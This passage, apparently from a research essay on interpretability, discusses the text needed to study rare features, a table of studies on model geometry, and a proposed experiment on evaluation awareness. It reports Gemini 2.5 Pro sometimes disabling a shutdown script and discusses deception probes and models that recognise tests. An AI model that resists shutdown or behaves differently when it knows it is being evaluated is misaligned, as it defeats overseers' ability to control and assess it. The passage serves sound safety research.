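Rare features also require a lot of text. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, they should both be active on about Np² of N tokens. A researcher needs 5/p² tokens to expect five such coincidences, enough that finding none would be informative. That is 5 million tokens if each feature is active on one token in a thousand, but 50 billion if each is active on one in a hundred thousand. With trillions of pairs to test, many would still show no coincidences by chance, so the researcher would need even more text. Block-sparse featurizers avoid the pairwise search by learning groups of features during training, though Fel and colleagues limited their conclusions about them to vision models.

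The alternatives can take very little effort. When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A shape search would have to reveal something that this kind of investigation misses. Goodfire expects increasingly capable research agents to collect geometric evidence at scale, which could reduce the human labour but not the amount of text needed to study rare features.

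### The models studied

Very little of the evidence on either side comes from frontier systems.

| Evidence | Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | Engels and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2-small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 0.1 to 8 billion |
| Number helix | Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025 | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 8 billion |
| Deception probes | Boxo and colleagues, 2025 | Llama and Qwen models | 1.5 to 14 billion |
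| Vector for evaluation awareness | Anthropic, as told by Google DeepMind, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public |
| Comparison of candidate shapes | Tiblias and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | 2 to 70 billion |
| Steering along curves | Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion |
| Curved steering of behaviours | Raval and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-3.5-mini | 1 to 4 billion |
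| Character-count curve | Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public |

Neither Claude model in the table is a current frontier model. The evidence from Sonnet 4.5, the newer one, is about a straight vector, and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku was not part of a comparison on a safety task. Google DeepMind doesn't count models as small as GPT-2-small among its "robustly useful" settings, because their quirks may not generalise. Goodfire could reply that number circles recur across several model families, so they are less likely to be quirks of one network.

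Larger models could favour either approach. Boxo and colleagues found that linear probes for deception performed no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy in models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90 per cent in versions trained for reasoning. So straight directions became more useful with scale, at least over this range. Wider models also have more room to give related values separate directions, as Prieto and colleagues' wider autoencoders did for the months.

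More capable models may represent concepts that small ones lack. For example, researchers could not study strong evaluation awareness until models showed it. Some of these newer concepts may vary by degree. Current systems also work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, so a shape measured at one token may explain little of a decision that develops over thousands of tokens. A straight direction measured at one token has the same limitation.

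A developer with access to a frontier model could test how the model represents evaluation awareness. Researchers would write prompts ranging from obvious tests to obvious real use, with many ambiguous cases between them, and see whether the average activations lie on a line, on a curve or in separate clusters. They could then compare a single steering vector, separate vectors for different groups of prompts, and a fitted curve, measuring both the change in misaligned behaviour and any damage to other abilities. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help show whether the change came from reduced awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention. Google DeepMind describes telling these two causes apart as a core difficulty in this work.
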